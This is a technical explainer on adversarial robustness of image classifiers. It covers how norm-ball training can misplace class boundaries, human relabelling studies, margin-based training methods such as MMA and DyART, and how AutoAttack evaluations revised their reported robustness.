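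The stated limit also makes comparisons fair. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the leaderboard, repeats Carlini's criticisms of an earlier benchmark, DeepSec, including that it tested defences under threat models they had not been trained for and used excessively large perturbations. These criticisms partly apply to a ranking that puts an ℓ∞-trained network 14th in ℓ1. Such a ranking is useful to someone who has to choose a network without knowing what attackers will do, but it is an unfair test of whether the training method achieved its aim.

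Certification also needs a defined region, because a proof must apply to a specified set of inputs. For a given norm and radius, certificates give a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, and attacks give an upper bound. Some methods, such as randomised smoothing, certify a separate radius for each image, so they can produce a curve of lower bounds across radii.

Carlini and colleagues concede that norm balls match real threats poorly, but defend their use by arguing that a model that fails against such simple perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. They also recommend testing at a range of perturbation sizes. A robustness curve shows the scores across that range, including the score at the stated radius.

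## Can training inside a norm ball misplace the class boundary?

Adversarial training trains a network to give the same answer everywhere in the norm ball around each training example. If the true class boundary passes through the ball, part of the ball belongs to another class, and the network learns a wrong answer there. This has happened with handwritten digits at radii that researchers regularly use. It is probably much rarer at the standard radius for colour photographs, though recent tests with people suggest it does occur.

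### Two opposite errors

An ordinary adversarial example is an input with a small change that alters a classifier's answer but not the true label. A classifier can also make the opposite error, keeping its answer when a small change alters the true label. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) call this an *invariance-based adversarial example* in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*.

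In a one-dimensional example, a photograph of a cat is at position 0 on a line, and pictures further right look more like a dog. People start to call the picture a dog at position 1, so the true boundary is there. The nearest dog in the training data is at position 4. With a radius of 1.5, the cat's ball runs from −1.5 to 1.5 and the dog's from 2.5 to 5.5. Training labels the first ball "cat" and the second "dog", so the learned boundary falls between 1.5 and 2.5. The network therefore classifies every picture between 1 and 1.5 as a cat, although people would call it a dog. The standard test cannot detect this error because it also applies the original label to the whole ball, so it counts both images as robust.

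A radius just under 1 removes that error but may leave the other one. Suppose moving the cat picture upwards only changes the background, and people still call it a cat at a height of 3. The network's answer can then change anywhere between heights 1 and 3. No single radius rules out both errors when some harmless changes are larger in the chosen norm than some changes that alter the label.

It is easy to change the true class of a photograph without leaving a norm ball. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replace a goldfinch with a pineapple at an ℓ2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch clear. They also prove that finding a distance measure that avoids this mismatch is as hard as solving the classification problem. With such a measure, one stored example per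 class would be enough to label any input, since the nearest example would always have the right label.

One classifier can make both errors. Jacobsen and colleagues use two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and a classifier that measures a point's distance from the centre using only the first 490 coordinates. It is almost perfect on ordinary test points. But an attacker can enlarge the last ten coordinates of a point on the inner sphere until it lies on the outer sphere, and the prediction stays "inner". An attacker can also take a point on the outer sphere, shrink its first 490 coordinates and enlarge the last ten, so that the point stays on the outer sphere but the prediction changes to "inner". An ordinary attack finds only the second error.

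### Digits that people relabel

Most of the evidence comes from MNIST, whose images are 28 by 28 pixels with values from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust in large norm balls. They tested ℓ∞ radii of 0.3 and 0.4, roughly ten times the 8/255 (about 0.03) used for CIFAR-10.

The same five researchers wrote both papers, and they built the altered digits in the same way, without consulting any classifier:

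1. Take a test digit, say an 8, and all training digits of other classes.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize the training digits slightly, and look for a version that lies close to the 8.
3. For ℓ0, which counts changed pixels, group the pixels that differ strongly into clusters and copy only some of the clusters onto the 8. A generative model picks the most plausible result.
4. For ℓ∞, blend the 8 towards the other digit as far as the radius allows.

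The successful ℓ0 changes altered about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. In the 2020 paper, this happened for 55% of the ℓ0 images, 21% of the ℓ∞ images at radius 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. At radius 0.4, 88% of these changed label, so the automated search missed many possible label changes.

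Some of these counts are doubtful. Both papers report that 34 of the 100 ℓ0 images kept their old label and 18 had no consensus, which leaves 48 whose label changed, rather than 55. The text of the 2019 paper gives 48, and it gives 14 rather than 21 for ℓ∞ at 0.3. The higher figures may include images whose most common label changed without reaching 70%.

The next step was to run networks on the relabelled images. In the table, robust accuracy uses the original labels, as usual, and agreement uses the new labels people gave. ABS classifies a digit by how well a model of each class can reproduce it, and Binary-ABS first turns every pixel black or white.

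| Classifier | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreement with people at 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 0% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 8% | 0% | 14% | 18% |
| PGD training at 0.3 | 92% | 7% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 60% | 0% | 8% |

The two classifiers with the best standard scores agreed least with people. On the ℓ0 images, the ordinary network agreed with people 80% of the time, while five robust classifiers agreed 27% to 58% of the time.

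The agreement figures at 0.3 come from only about 21 images, and the comparison depends on which ordinary network is used. In the 2019 paper, a different ordinary network scored 54% on the ℓ0 images and 0% on the ℓ∞ ones, no better than most of the robust classifiers. The 2020 paper includes a more convincing, controlled comparison, in which Tramèr and colleagues trained one architecture at a series of ℓ∞ radii from 0 to 0.4. Agreement with people fell as the radius grew, and even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary one.

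A certificate doesn't protect against this error, because it guarantees only that the network keeps the original label, which may no longer be right after the change. One published network was proven to keep the correct original label on at least 87% of test digits under any ℓ∞ change up to 0.4. On 100 digits altered automatically at that radius, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time.

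A network can learn such a boundary and still do well on ordinary test digits. Tramèr and colleagues explain this by *overly robust features*, which predict the dataset's labels even under large perturbations but have little to do with what people look at. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to an 8, even after ℓ∞ changes of 0.4.

A toy dataset makes the idea exact. One feature is +½ or −½ and decides the true label. A second is +1 or −1 and nearly always matches the label in the collected data, but barely correlates with it in the wider world. An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.99 can flip the sign of the first feature but not the second. A classifier that uses only the second feature therefore has almost perfect robust accuracy on the collected data, yet the attacker can make it disagree with the true label on every input. On MNIST, rotating and shifting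 the training digits weakened features like the second one and raised the networks' agreement with people, but networks trained at large radii still did worse than the ordinary network.

### Two spheres and two norms

The choice of norm also affects where the boundary ends up, even when the classes are far apart. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) show this in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* with two concentric spheres, one for each class. For each norm, they consider the boundary of points equally far from both classes.

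Suppose the radii are 1 and 3. In ℓ2, the equidistant boundary is the sphere of radius 2, at a distance of 1 from each class. In ℓ∞, balls are cubes. Rest a small cube on top of the inner sphere and enlarge it until its upper corners touch the outer sphere. Its centre is then equally far from both classes in ℓ∞. In $n$ dimensions, the half-width Δ of this cube satisfies

$$(n-1)\Delta^2 + (1+2\Delta)^2 = 9.$$

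The solution is 0.93 in two dimensions, 0.26 in 100 and 0.05 in 3,072, the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image. It shrinks because a cube's corners lie farther from its centre in higher dimensions, so a smaller cube reaches the outer sphere. In 3,072 dimensions, the ℓ∞ boundary therefore passes within 0.05 of the inner sphere, and an ℓ2 perturbation of that size can cross it, whereas the ℓ2 boundary is robust to perturbations up to size 1.

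Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that no single boundary can be optimally robust in all norms. They use this to defend Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, whose accuracy other researchers had measured at 35% under ℓ2 attacks and 0% under ℓ0 attacks. Those researchers blamed overfitting to ℓ∞, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that the network learned the boundary that ℓ∞ training is meant to produce.

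The conclusion is correct, but the example of the spheres does not prove it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell judge a boundary by its smallest margin over all inputs, and by that measure the sphere of radius 2 is also the best possible boundary in ℓ∞. Reaching it from either class takes a move of ℓ2 length at least 1, which must change some coordinate by at least $1/\sqrt{n}$, so its ℓ∞ margin is at least that large. No boundary can have a larger margin, because the two classes come within $2/\sqrt{n}$ of each other in ℓ∞.

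Even with only two training points in the plane, the largest ℓ2 margin and the largest ℓ∞ margin can require different labels for the same point. If one class is at (0, 0) and the other is at (3, 4), the largest margin that both can have is 2.5 in ℓ2 and 2 in ℓ∞. The point (1.1, 2.1) is 2.37 from the first class in ℓ2, so a boundary with the largest ℓ2 margin must give it the first label. But it is 1.9 from the second class in ℓ∞, so a boundary with the largest ℓ∞ margin must give it the second.

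### Covering the data with balls

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also argue that balls around training points cover too little of the space. They assume each class lies on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input, and ask how many training points a method needs to classify every point within ε of that surface correctly.

Their main example has two flat parallel plates of $k$ dimensions, one per class, at a distance of 2. Take a point at height ε above its own plate, at a sideways distance δ from the nearest training point. In their model, adversarial training guarantees the right answer only inside balls of radius 1 around the training points, so the point is safe if

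$$\varepsilon^2 + \delta^2 \le 1.$$

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, only needs that training point to be nearer than the other plate:

$$\varepsilon^2 + \delta^2 \le (2-\varepsilon)^2.$$

For ε = 0.5, the largest permitted δ is 0.87 for the balls and 1.41 for nearest neighbours. This difference compounds with each dimension, so on a $k$-dimensional plate ball-based training needs at least $2^{k/2}$ times as many points as nearest neighbours, which is about a thousand times when $k$ is 20.

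An experiment with two-dimensional plates gave a similar result. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks with PGD at radius 1 on 450, 1,682 and 6,498 points. More points helped, but attacks smaller than 1 still succeeded, and they succeeded more easily as the dimension of the surrounding space increased. A nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 points withstood all the attacks.

Images fit these assumptions poorly. The proof assumes nothing about the trained network's behaviour outside the balls, whereas real networks usually keep predicting the same class for some distance beyond them, so the factor of $2^{k/2}$ is not an estimate for CIFAR-10. The comparison also favours nearest-neighbour classifiers by assuming that the training points cover each class densely. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that two classes can be well separated while an image still lies closer to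 the other class than to any other example of its own. A nearest-neighbour classifier gets such an image wrong even without an attack.

The results were mixed on MNIST, which comes closer to the assumptions. Attacks of radius 0.5 against a PGD-trained network reduced its accuracy to 0%, while nearest neighbours still labelled 78% of the same images correctly. But when Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attacked the nearest-neighbour classifier directly, it failed and the network did not. Some of the resulting images had started to look like other digits. The network labelled one of them 0 with a confidence of 0.91, although Khoury and Hadfield-Menell thought most people would call it an 8. Part of the network's apparent advantage in this second test was therefore the invariance error.

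### A bound on the usable radius

In *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones use the training data alone to derive R*, a limit on how large a ball can safely be. For each image, they take its nearest neighbours in another class, as many as the image has values (3,072 for CIFAR-10). A flat boundary can separate the image from these neighbours. They then find the weighted average of the neighbours that lies closest to the image. If the image moved to this average, no flat boundary could separate it from the neighbours. R* is the smallest ℓ2 distance from any image to such an average.

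Beyond R*, if the blend still belongs to the original class, a robust network needs a more complicated boundary. If the blend belongs to another class or to none, training at that distance uses a wrong label.

For CIFAR-10, R* is 0.578, less than half of 1.375, which is half the smallest distance between images of different classes. For SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the paper gives R* as 0.255 in one table and 0.525 in another. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, R* is larger than half the smallest distance between classes, so it sets no tighter limit.

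Kienitz and colleagues looked at the 132 CIFAR-10 blends that lie within 1.375 of their original image. Most were very blurred, with no recognisable object, so the researchers treat R* as the radius at which label noise begins. Robust networks mostly gave these blends the original image's label. One did so 94% of the time, compared with 50% for the same architecture after ordinary training.

To see how such points affect training, they trained networks in the ordinary way on a mix of blends and original CIFAR-10 training images. This is a less direct test than adversarial training at a larger radius. The 132 blends were too few to affect training on the full dataset, so they used only small samples of the original images. As the proportion of blends rose, test accuracy fell and accuracy under a single-step attack rose.

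They then added a larger set of 26,608 blends to the whole dataset. When each blend had the original image's label, test accuracy fell, accuracy under Gaussian noise rose from 52.1% to 60.0%, and accuracy under defocus blur fell from 69.1% to 64.7%. When each blend had the neighbours' label, test accuracy rose on CIFAR-10 but fell on SVHN. If the blends were pure label noise, either label should have hurt accuracy on both datasets.

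R* is hard to apply as a limit on standard training. The usual ℓ2 radius for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which is below the R* of 0.578. Kienitz and colleagues point out that an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 exceeds 0.578 in ℓ2 once about 340 values change by the full amount. But a blend lies in one particular direction, and a perturbation of the same length in another direction may leave the picture clear.

### Holding perturbations back

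A different approach keeps the large radius and weakens the perturbations that would change the true label. *Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Huang, Menkovski and colleagues, 2021) starts from a definition of robust error that covers both kinds of mistake. An input counts as an error if its ball contains any point where the network's prediction differs from that point's own true label. The ideal training example is then the point in the ball with the highest loss among those that keep the input's true label.

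Nobody can compute this, because it requires knowing the true boundary. The method approximates it with a second network. An attack first finds a full perturbation δ. The second network then produces a mask $M$, with a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel value, and the classifier trains on

$$x'_{\text{cal}} = x + M \odot \delta,$$

where ⊙ multiplies value by value. Training pushes the mask towards two goals. The classifier's output on the masked image should stay close to its output on the fully perturbed one, and the classifier should still give the masked image its original label. A weight β₁ sets the importance of the second goal. On MNIST, the masks were low on the strokes of the digit and high on the background, so they mostly spared the part that people read.

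The results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. TRADES is a training loss that balances accuracy on clean images against stable predictions inside the ball. C&W here means PGD with a loss based on differences between class scores.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | C&W | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.0% | 51.9% | 50.9% | 55.1% |
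| TRADES | 82.8% | 51.7% | 50.9% | 54.9% |
| Calibrated, β₁ = 0.05 | 84.2% | 54.5% | 51.3% | 56.3% |
| Calibrated, β₁ = 0.3 | 88.1% | 50.1% | 48.8% | not reported |

With the small β₁, the gain over standard adversarial training was 2.6 points under PGD but only 0.4 under C&W, so much of it may be specific to PGD. On a larger network, the gain under C&W was 1.8 points. Huang and colleagues did not report AutoAttack results. With the large β₁, clean accuracy rose by 5 points and robustness fell by about 2. Removing the mask clearly lowered clean accuracy.

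The method also worked at larger radii. On MNIST, standard adversarial training at radius 0.4 failed to train, while the calibrated version reached 99.1% clean accuracy and 96.2% accuracy under PGD attacks of radius 0.3. However, these scores treat the original labels as correct, and people label some digits differently after perturbations of that radius.

It is less clear that the mask keeps perturbations on the right side of the true boundary. The second goal relies on the classifier's prediction, so the mask depends on the *learned* boundary. If the classifier already labels some dogs as cats, this goal does not make the mask limit a perturbation that turns a cat into one of those dogs. Huang and colleagues did not ask people to label the masked images.

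Addepalli, Jain and Sriramanan (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, address the same difficulty at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, where some perturbations change people's answers and others do not. Their method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, is designed to match the network's predictions to people's during training. They report the best results of the time at 16/255 and better results than TRADES and PGD training at 8/255. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies heavily altered images that a network still labels correctly, and calls the relation between training at small radii and behaviour under very large perturbations an open question.

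### Are the standard radii small enough?

The usual reply is that standard radii are too small for true labels to change. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) support this by measuring the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes in each of four datasets, with pixel values from 0 to 1. One of the datasets, Restricted ImageNet, contains a subset of ImageNet's classes.

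| Dataset | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Radius they take as typical | Training distance divided by radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 | 36 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 | 3.0 |

All the distances are more than twice the radius, so balls around images of different classes do not overlap. Yang and colleagues excluded three SVHN images and a handful of duplicate or very noisy ImageNet images from these figures. They conclude that some classifier could label every point in every ball correctly, so robustness need not reduce accuracy, a claim discussed in a later section. They acknowledge that they measured samples, not the full distribution of images.

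However, these distances are poor evidence about true labels. In the example of the cat and the dog, the nearest dog was at position 4 and the true boundary at position 1. In real data from MNIST, the classes are at least 0.737 apart, so balls of radius 0.3 never overlap, yet people gave different labels to between 14 and 21 of 100 digits altered within that radius. Separation guarantees that no two training examples contradict each other, so a network can learn an overly robust boundary without making errors on its training data.

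Only people can judge whether a perturbation changes an image's label. The older evidence on photographs comes from radii larger than the standard one. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which perturbations of 16/255 made a cat resemble a shower curtain, 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images, and 32/255 could turn one CIFAR-10 class into another.

More recent work finds that attacks can change an image's correct label in the standard setting too. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people the CIFAR-10 images, altered by AutoAttack, that had fooled their best network. From this small study they estimate that human accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, because some attacked images no longer match their original labels. If that is right, people could not close about 10 of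 the 26 percentage points between the network's accuracy under attack and a perfect score.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes similar cases on CIFAR-100. With perturbations of at most 8/255, one attack turned a house into what most people called a road, and another turned the sea into a mountain. Both works used attacks on somewhat robust networks. Such attacks probably have to alter what a picture shows to succeed, so these changes may be much rarer in attacks on ordinary networks.

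A change of label is a stricter criterion than a visible change. In the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people were good at spotting perturbations of 8/255 and poor at spotting small ones, but a person can see that a picture of a cat has been altered and still call it a cat. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) uses the stricter criterion and defines adversarial perturbations to exclude any that change the true label.

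Researchers have little guidance on what radius to choose for less familiar kinds of image. *SORA* (2026) trains networks on TissueMNIST, a set of greyscale images of kidney cells, with a radius of only 3/255 to avoid changing the true labels.

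## Does training on the nearest boundary point give more robustness?

Training on nearest boundary points has matched good norm-ball training on CIFAR-10 but has not clearly beaten it. In the main comparison, the strongest boundary method, DyART, reaches 54.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 54.28% for the norm-ball method TRADES. An older boundary method, MMA training, reaches 44.02%, about nine points below ordinary adversarial training.

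Boundary methods should in theory give more robustness than norm-ball training, because robust accuracy depends on margins and norm-ball training lowers a loss that is only loosely related to them.

### Lower loss, smaller margin

The linear classifier from the first section has weights (3, 4) and gives the input (1, 1) a score of 7 and an ℓ2 margin of 1.4. If adversarial training uses an ℓ2 radius of 2.5, the worst score in that ball is 7 − 5 × 2.5 = −5.5. An update that changes the weights to (1, 3) raises the worst score to about −3.9, so the training loss falls. But the update also moves the boundary closer to the input, reducing the margin to 4/√10, or about 1.26.

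Ding and colleagues prove what can happen to one input's margin when an update lowers the worst loss in its ball. The answer depends on how the radius compares with the margin before the update:

- If the radius equals the margin, the worst point in the ball is a tie. Any lower loss leaves the ball without errors, so the margin must grow.
- If the radius is smaller than the margin, the ball had no errors and still has none. The margin can shrink, but it stays above the radius.
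- If the radius is larger than the margin, as in the example, the margin can move either way. The update only pushes away the points that are as badly wrong as the old worst point. In the example, their distance grows from 2.5 to 3.0 while the boundary moves in.

Inputs with margins below the radius are the ones that still need robustness, and the theorem gives no guarantee for them.

Training at a large radius should therefore go better if the radius starts small and grows, because fewer inputs have margins smaller than the radius early on. Ding and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 24/255. When the radius was fixed from the start, training failed, and the network classified about 10% of images correctly with or without an attack. When the radius grew from zero over 50 epochs (passes through the training data), the network reached 58.4% clean accuracy and 41.1% robust accuracy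 at 8/255.

### How fast the boundary moves

A margin can also shrink because each update averages over many images, and a change that helps one may hurt another. For example, the same linear classifier has a margin of 0.4 on (2, −1) and 1 on (−1, 2), two more inputs that belong on the positive side. The boundary is a line through the origin, and the two inputs lie along it in opposite directions from the origin. Changing the weights to (3.4, 3.7) rotates the line about the origin, away from the first input, whose margin rises to 0.62, and towards the second, whose margin falls to 0.80.

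Xu and colleagues measure this effect in a real network by treating training as a continuous process and calculating the speed at which the boundary moves away from each image. Here θ(t) denotes the parameters at time t, φ the logit margin, R the margin of an input $x$, and $\hat{x}$ its nearest boundary point.

1. The nearest boundary point stays on the boundary as training proceeds, so φ at $\hat{x}$ is always zero and its rate of change is zero too:

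$$\nabla_x \phi(\hat{x}) \cdot \hat{x}' + \nabla_\theta \phi(\hat{x}) \cdot \theta' = 0.$$

2. Because $\hat{x}$ is the closest boundary point, the distance from $x$ grows fastest in the direction in which the logit margin falls. With ℓq for the dual norm,

$$\nabla_{\hat{x}} \|\hat{x} - x\|_p = -\frac{\nabla_x \phi(\hat{x})}{\|\nabla_x \phi(\hat{x})\|_q}.$$

3. The speed of the boundary is the rate of change of this distance:

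$$\frac{dR}{dt} = -\frac{\nabla_x \phi(\hat{x}) \cdot \hat{x}'}{\|\nabla_x \phi(\hat{x})\|_q}.$$

4. Step 1 gives the numerator in terms of the parameters:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{\nabla_\theta \phi(\hat{x}) \cdot \theta'}{\|\nabla_x \phi(\hat{x})\|_q}.$$

In words, the speed is how fast training raises the correct class's lead at the boundary point, divided by how steeply that lead changes with distance. A positive speed means that the margin is growing. (The steps assume a smooth boundary and a smooth norm. The ℓ∞ norm has corners and needs a more careful argument, though the formula has the same form.)

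Since the formula holds for any small change of the parameters, it also gives the gradient of the margin:

$$\nabla_\theta R = \frac{\nabla_\theta \phi(\hat{x})}{\|\nabla_x \phi(\hat{x})\|_q}.$$

The linear example confirms it. For the input (1, 1), the nearest boundary point in ℓ2 is (0.16, −0.12) and the steepness is 5, so the margin's gradient with respect to the two weights is (0.032, −0.024). Raising the second weight should therefore reduce the margin, even though it raises the input's score. Changing that weight from 4 to 5 raises the score from 7 to 8 but reduces the margin from 1.40 to 1.37.

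Xu and colleagues computed these speeds for one step of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, starting from two models. The boundary was moving closer to 28.8% of the points with margins under 8/255 in one model and 29.4% in the other. They call this *conflicting dynamics*.

That is a large share of the vulnerable points, but it comes from a single step. A later step can undo the damage, and adversarial training does raise most margins in the end. The percentages also count every point the boundary moves toward equally, however small the move. They show that adversarial training partly counteracts its own gains, but they don't measure how much robustness is lost as a result.

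### MMA training

*Max-Margin Adversarial* (MMA) training, which Ding and colleagues introduced in 2018, tries to raise margins directly. It treats the two kinds of training image differently. Images that the network gets wrong have no margin to enlarge, so they contribute an ordinary classification loss $J$. Correctly classified images contribute a penalty when their margin $d$ is below a target $d_{\max}$:

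$$\min_\theta \sum_{\text{correct}} \max\{0,\ d_{\max} - d(x,y)\} + \beta \sum_{\text{wrong}} J(x,y).$$

The difficulty is that the margin is itself the result of a search. The formula above gets round this, because it needs only gradients at the nearest boundary point. To increase the margin, one finds that point and trains the network to classify it correctly. The practical algorithm handles each batch in this way:

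1. Separate the images that the network currently gets right from those it gets wrong.
2. For each correct image, run PGD at the length that worked last time, then search along the line from the image through the result until the classes tie.
3. Store the new length. If it is below $d_{\max}$, add the boundary point to the training batch.
4. Update the network with the cross-entropy loss, giving wrong images full weight, correct unperturbed images a weight of one third and boundary points a weight of two thirds.

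So every image gets its own radius, which changes as its margin changes.

Step 4 departs from the exact gradient because it leaves out the division by steepness that Ding and colleagues derive. For a single image, this changes only the size of the step. In a batch, MMA also gives images whose scores change steeply at the boundary more influence than the exact gradient would.

Step 4 includes unperturbed images because of a problem in early runs. A network trained only on boundary points had nearly flat scores around each image, so PGD had little slope to follow and estimated the boundary point less accurately. Adding the loss on unperturbed images restored the slope.

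MMA enlarged small margins. Ding and colleagues followed 500 training images in two ℓ2 runs, one with MMA at a target of 3.0 and one with PGD training at a radius of 2.5. At the end of training, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05 with PGD, compared with 20.4% with MMA. However, the PGD radius was five times the usual 0.5, and fixed-radius training should do worst at a radius that large.

The main results were for the ℓ∞ norm. The attacks on each network were repeated PGD runs and perturbations transferred from attacks on the other networks in the study.

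| Training | Clean accuracy | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training at 8/255 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 12.3% |
| PGD training at 16/255 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 22.7% |
| MMA, target 12/255 | 88.6% | 68.0% | 43.4% | 11.5% |
| MMA, target 32/255 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 18.9% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 18.2% |

With the larger target, MMA roughly matches PGD training at 8/255 and does considerably better at 16/255, while losing less than a point of clean accuracy. MMA is also not very sensitive to the target, since raising it from 12/255 to 32/255 lowers clean accuracy by four points, while PGD training collapses at 24/255. TRADES was ahead of MMA at radii up to 12/255, and MMA was slightly ahead at larger radii.

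### What AutoAttack did to the MMA scores

When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the MMA network with the larger target, its robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 47.18% to 41.44%. Their results for the individual attacks, given below, show where the drop comes from. An *untargeted* attack accepts any wrong class, and a *targeted* one tries nine particular wrong classes in turn. Both score-ratio columns use APGD with a loss based on a ratio of score differences.

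| Network | Originally reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, score ratio, untargeted | APGD, score ratio, targeted | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 47.2% | 50.1% | 50.3% | 41.7% | 41.4% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.0% | 44.8% | 46.0% | 44.3% | 44.0% |
| TRADES (radius 0.031) | 56.4% | 55.3% | 54.0% | 53.1% | 53.1% |

Targeting specific wrong classes lowers the MMA score by 8.5 points and the other two scores by less than 2. Almost all of MMA's shortfall in robustness therefore comes from errors that a search for any wrong class misses.

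Careless testing probably doesn't explain why Ding and colleagues overestimated MMA's robustness by almost six points. The same attacks put TRADES at 52.9%, close to the 53.1% that AutoAttack later found at a marginally smaller radius, so something about the MMA network made it hard for them. Ding and colleagues also ran a gradient-free attack on 100 images to check for misleading gradients, and it found nothing new. That check probably had little chance of exposing the problem, because Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, leaves MMA at 55.5% when run alone.

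A small example in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows how an untargeted search can fail. A linear classifier gives the input $(x_1, x_2)$ the three scores $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. The input (0, −1) has scores 1, 0 and 0, so the first class wins. The example allows ℓ2 perturbations up to 0.8. Moving right raises the third score but lowers the second by the same amount, and moving left does the reverse. These changes offset each other, and the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy goes straight up to (0, −0.2), where the first class still wins by 0.2. Targeting the third class alone gives a diagonal move to about (0.57, −0.43), where the third score is 0.57 and the first is 0.43, so the classifier makes an error.

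The same mistake could weaken training, because MMA chooses its search direction with untargeted PGD. In the example, the line straight up reaches the boundary at a distance of 1, but the nearest boundary point is only 0.71 away. Training on the farther point doesn't directly move the nearer part of the boundary. Nobody has shown that this happened in the MMA network, but if it did, the network's remaining weak spots would be the ones that untargeted attacks miss.

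*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes another possible cause. An attack that raises the best wrong score minus the correct score follows the sum of two gradients, and one can outweigh the other. In the paper's one-dimensional example, the correct score changes steeply and draws the attack to +2, where the answer is still right, while following the wrong class's score alone would lead to −2 and an error. Ma and colleagues built an attack that pursues the two terms separately before combining them. On 6 of 17 defences, it lowered robust accuracy by more than two points compared with the best single attack they had tried before. They name label smoothing, which trains towards less extreme answers, as a major cause of the imbalance. MMA does not use label smoothing, so if MMA has this problem, something else causes it.

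The drop was specific to ℓ∞. The MMA network trained for ℓ2 had a reported robust accuracy of 66.18% at radius 0.5, and AutoAttack reduced this only to 66.09%, one of the smallest changes that Croce and Hein found. This rules out a general failure of training on boundary points. However, three of the four other networks in the ℓ2 comparison, all with slightly higher clean accuracy, were 1.6 to 6.8 points more robust than the MMA network, and the fourth was about level with it.

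*Controlling Neural Level Sets*, a boundary-based method from 2019, had even more misleading results in ℓ∞. APGD on the cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only slightly, from 81.3% on clean inputs to 79.7%, but the full AutoAttack reduced it to 40.2%.

### DyART

*Dynamics-Aware Robust Training* (DyART), from Xu and colleagues, also enlarges margins, but with three changes. It uses the full margin gradient, including the division by steepness. It searches for boundary points with the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack instead of along a single line. It also gives more weight to small margins, so that when two images would move the boundary in opposite directions, the boundary should move in the direction that helps the more vulnerable one.

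The training loss is the cross-entropy on unperturbed images plus λ times the average of a margin penalty over the correctly classified images:

$$h(R) = \begin{cases} \frac{1}{\alpha}\exp(-\alpha R) & \text{if } R < \gamma \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The penalty does not apply to images with margins above γ. Below γ, the push on an image is proportional to exp(−αR), so it is strongest at the boundary. The penalty is of no use until the network classifies most images correctly, so training starts with a period of ordinary training, called *burn-in*.

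Finding the nearest boundary point exactly is slow because the boundary has a separate piece for each wrong class. At every step, the search needs the gradient of every class score, which means ten gradients for CIFAR-10 and 200 for Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. DyART replaces the highest wrong score with a smooth approximation:

$$\phi(x;\beta) = z^y(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{y' \ne y}\exp\big(\beta z^{y'}(x)\big).$$

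The *soft decision boundary* is the set where this is zero, and each step towards it takes one gradient, however many classes there are. With ten classes, the smoothed term exceeds the highest wrong score by at most log(9)/β. The soft boundary therefore lies on the near side of the real one, so the distance to it never overstates the margin. The excess is at most 0.44 in DyART, which sets β = 5, and at most 2.2 in MMA, which uses the same smoothing with β = 1.

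Xu and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with one architecture, WideResNet-28-10, under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Training | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 53.20% |
| TRADES | 54.28% |
| MMA | 44.02% |
| DyART | 54.69% |

DyART beats TRADES by 0.41 points, or 41 images in a test set of 10,000, and tuning can produce a difference of that size. Ordinary adversarial training scores nine points more here than the original network of Mądry and colleagues does on the leaderboard, even though their network is larger, so the details of training matter far more than the choice between DyART and TRADES. The result for MMA is much clearer. It still scores far lower than the other methods with a bigger network, which raised its score by less than three points over the one that Croce and Hein tested.

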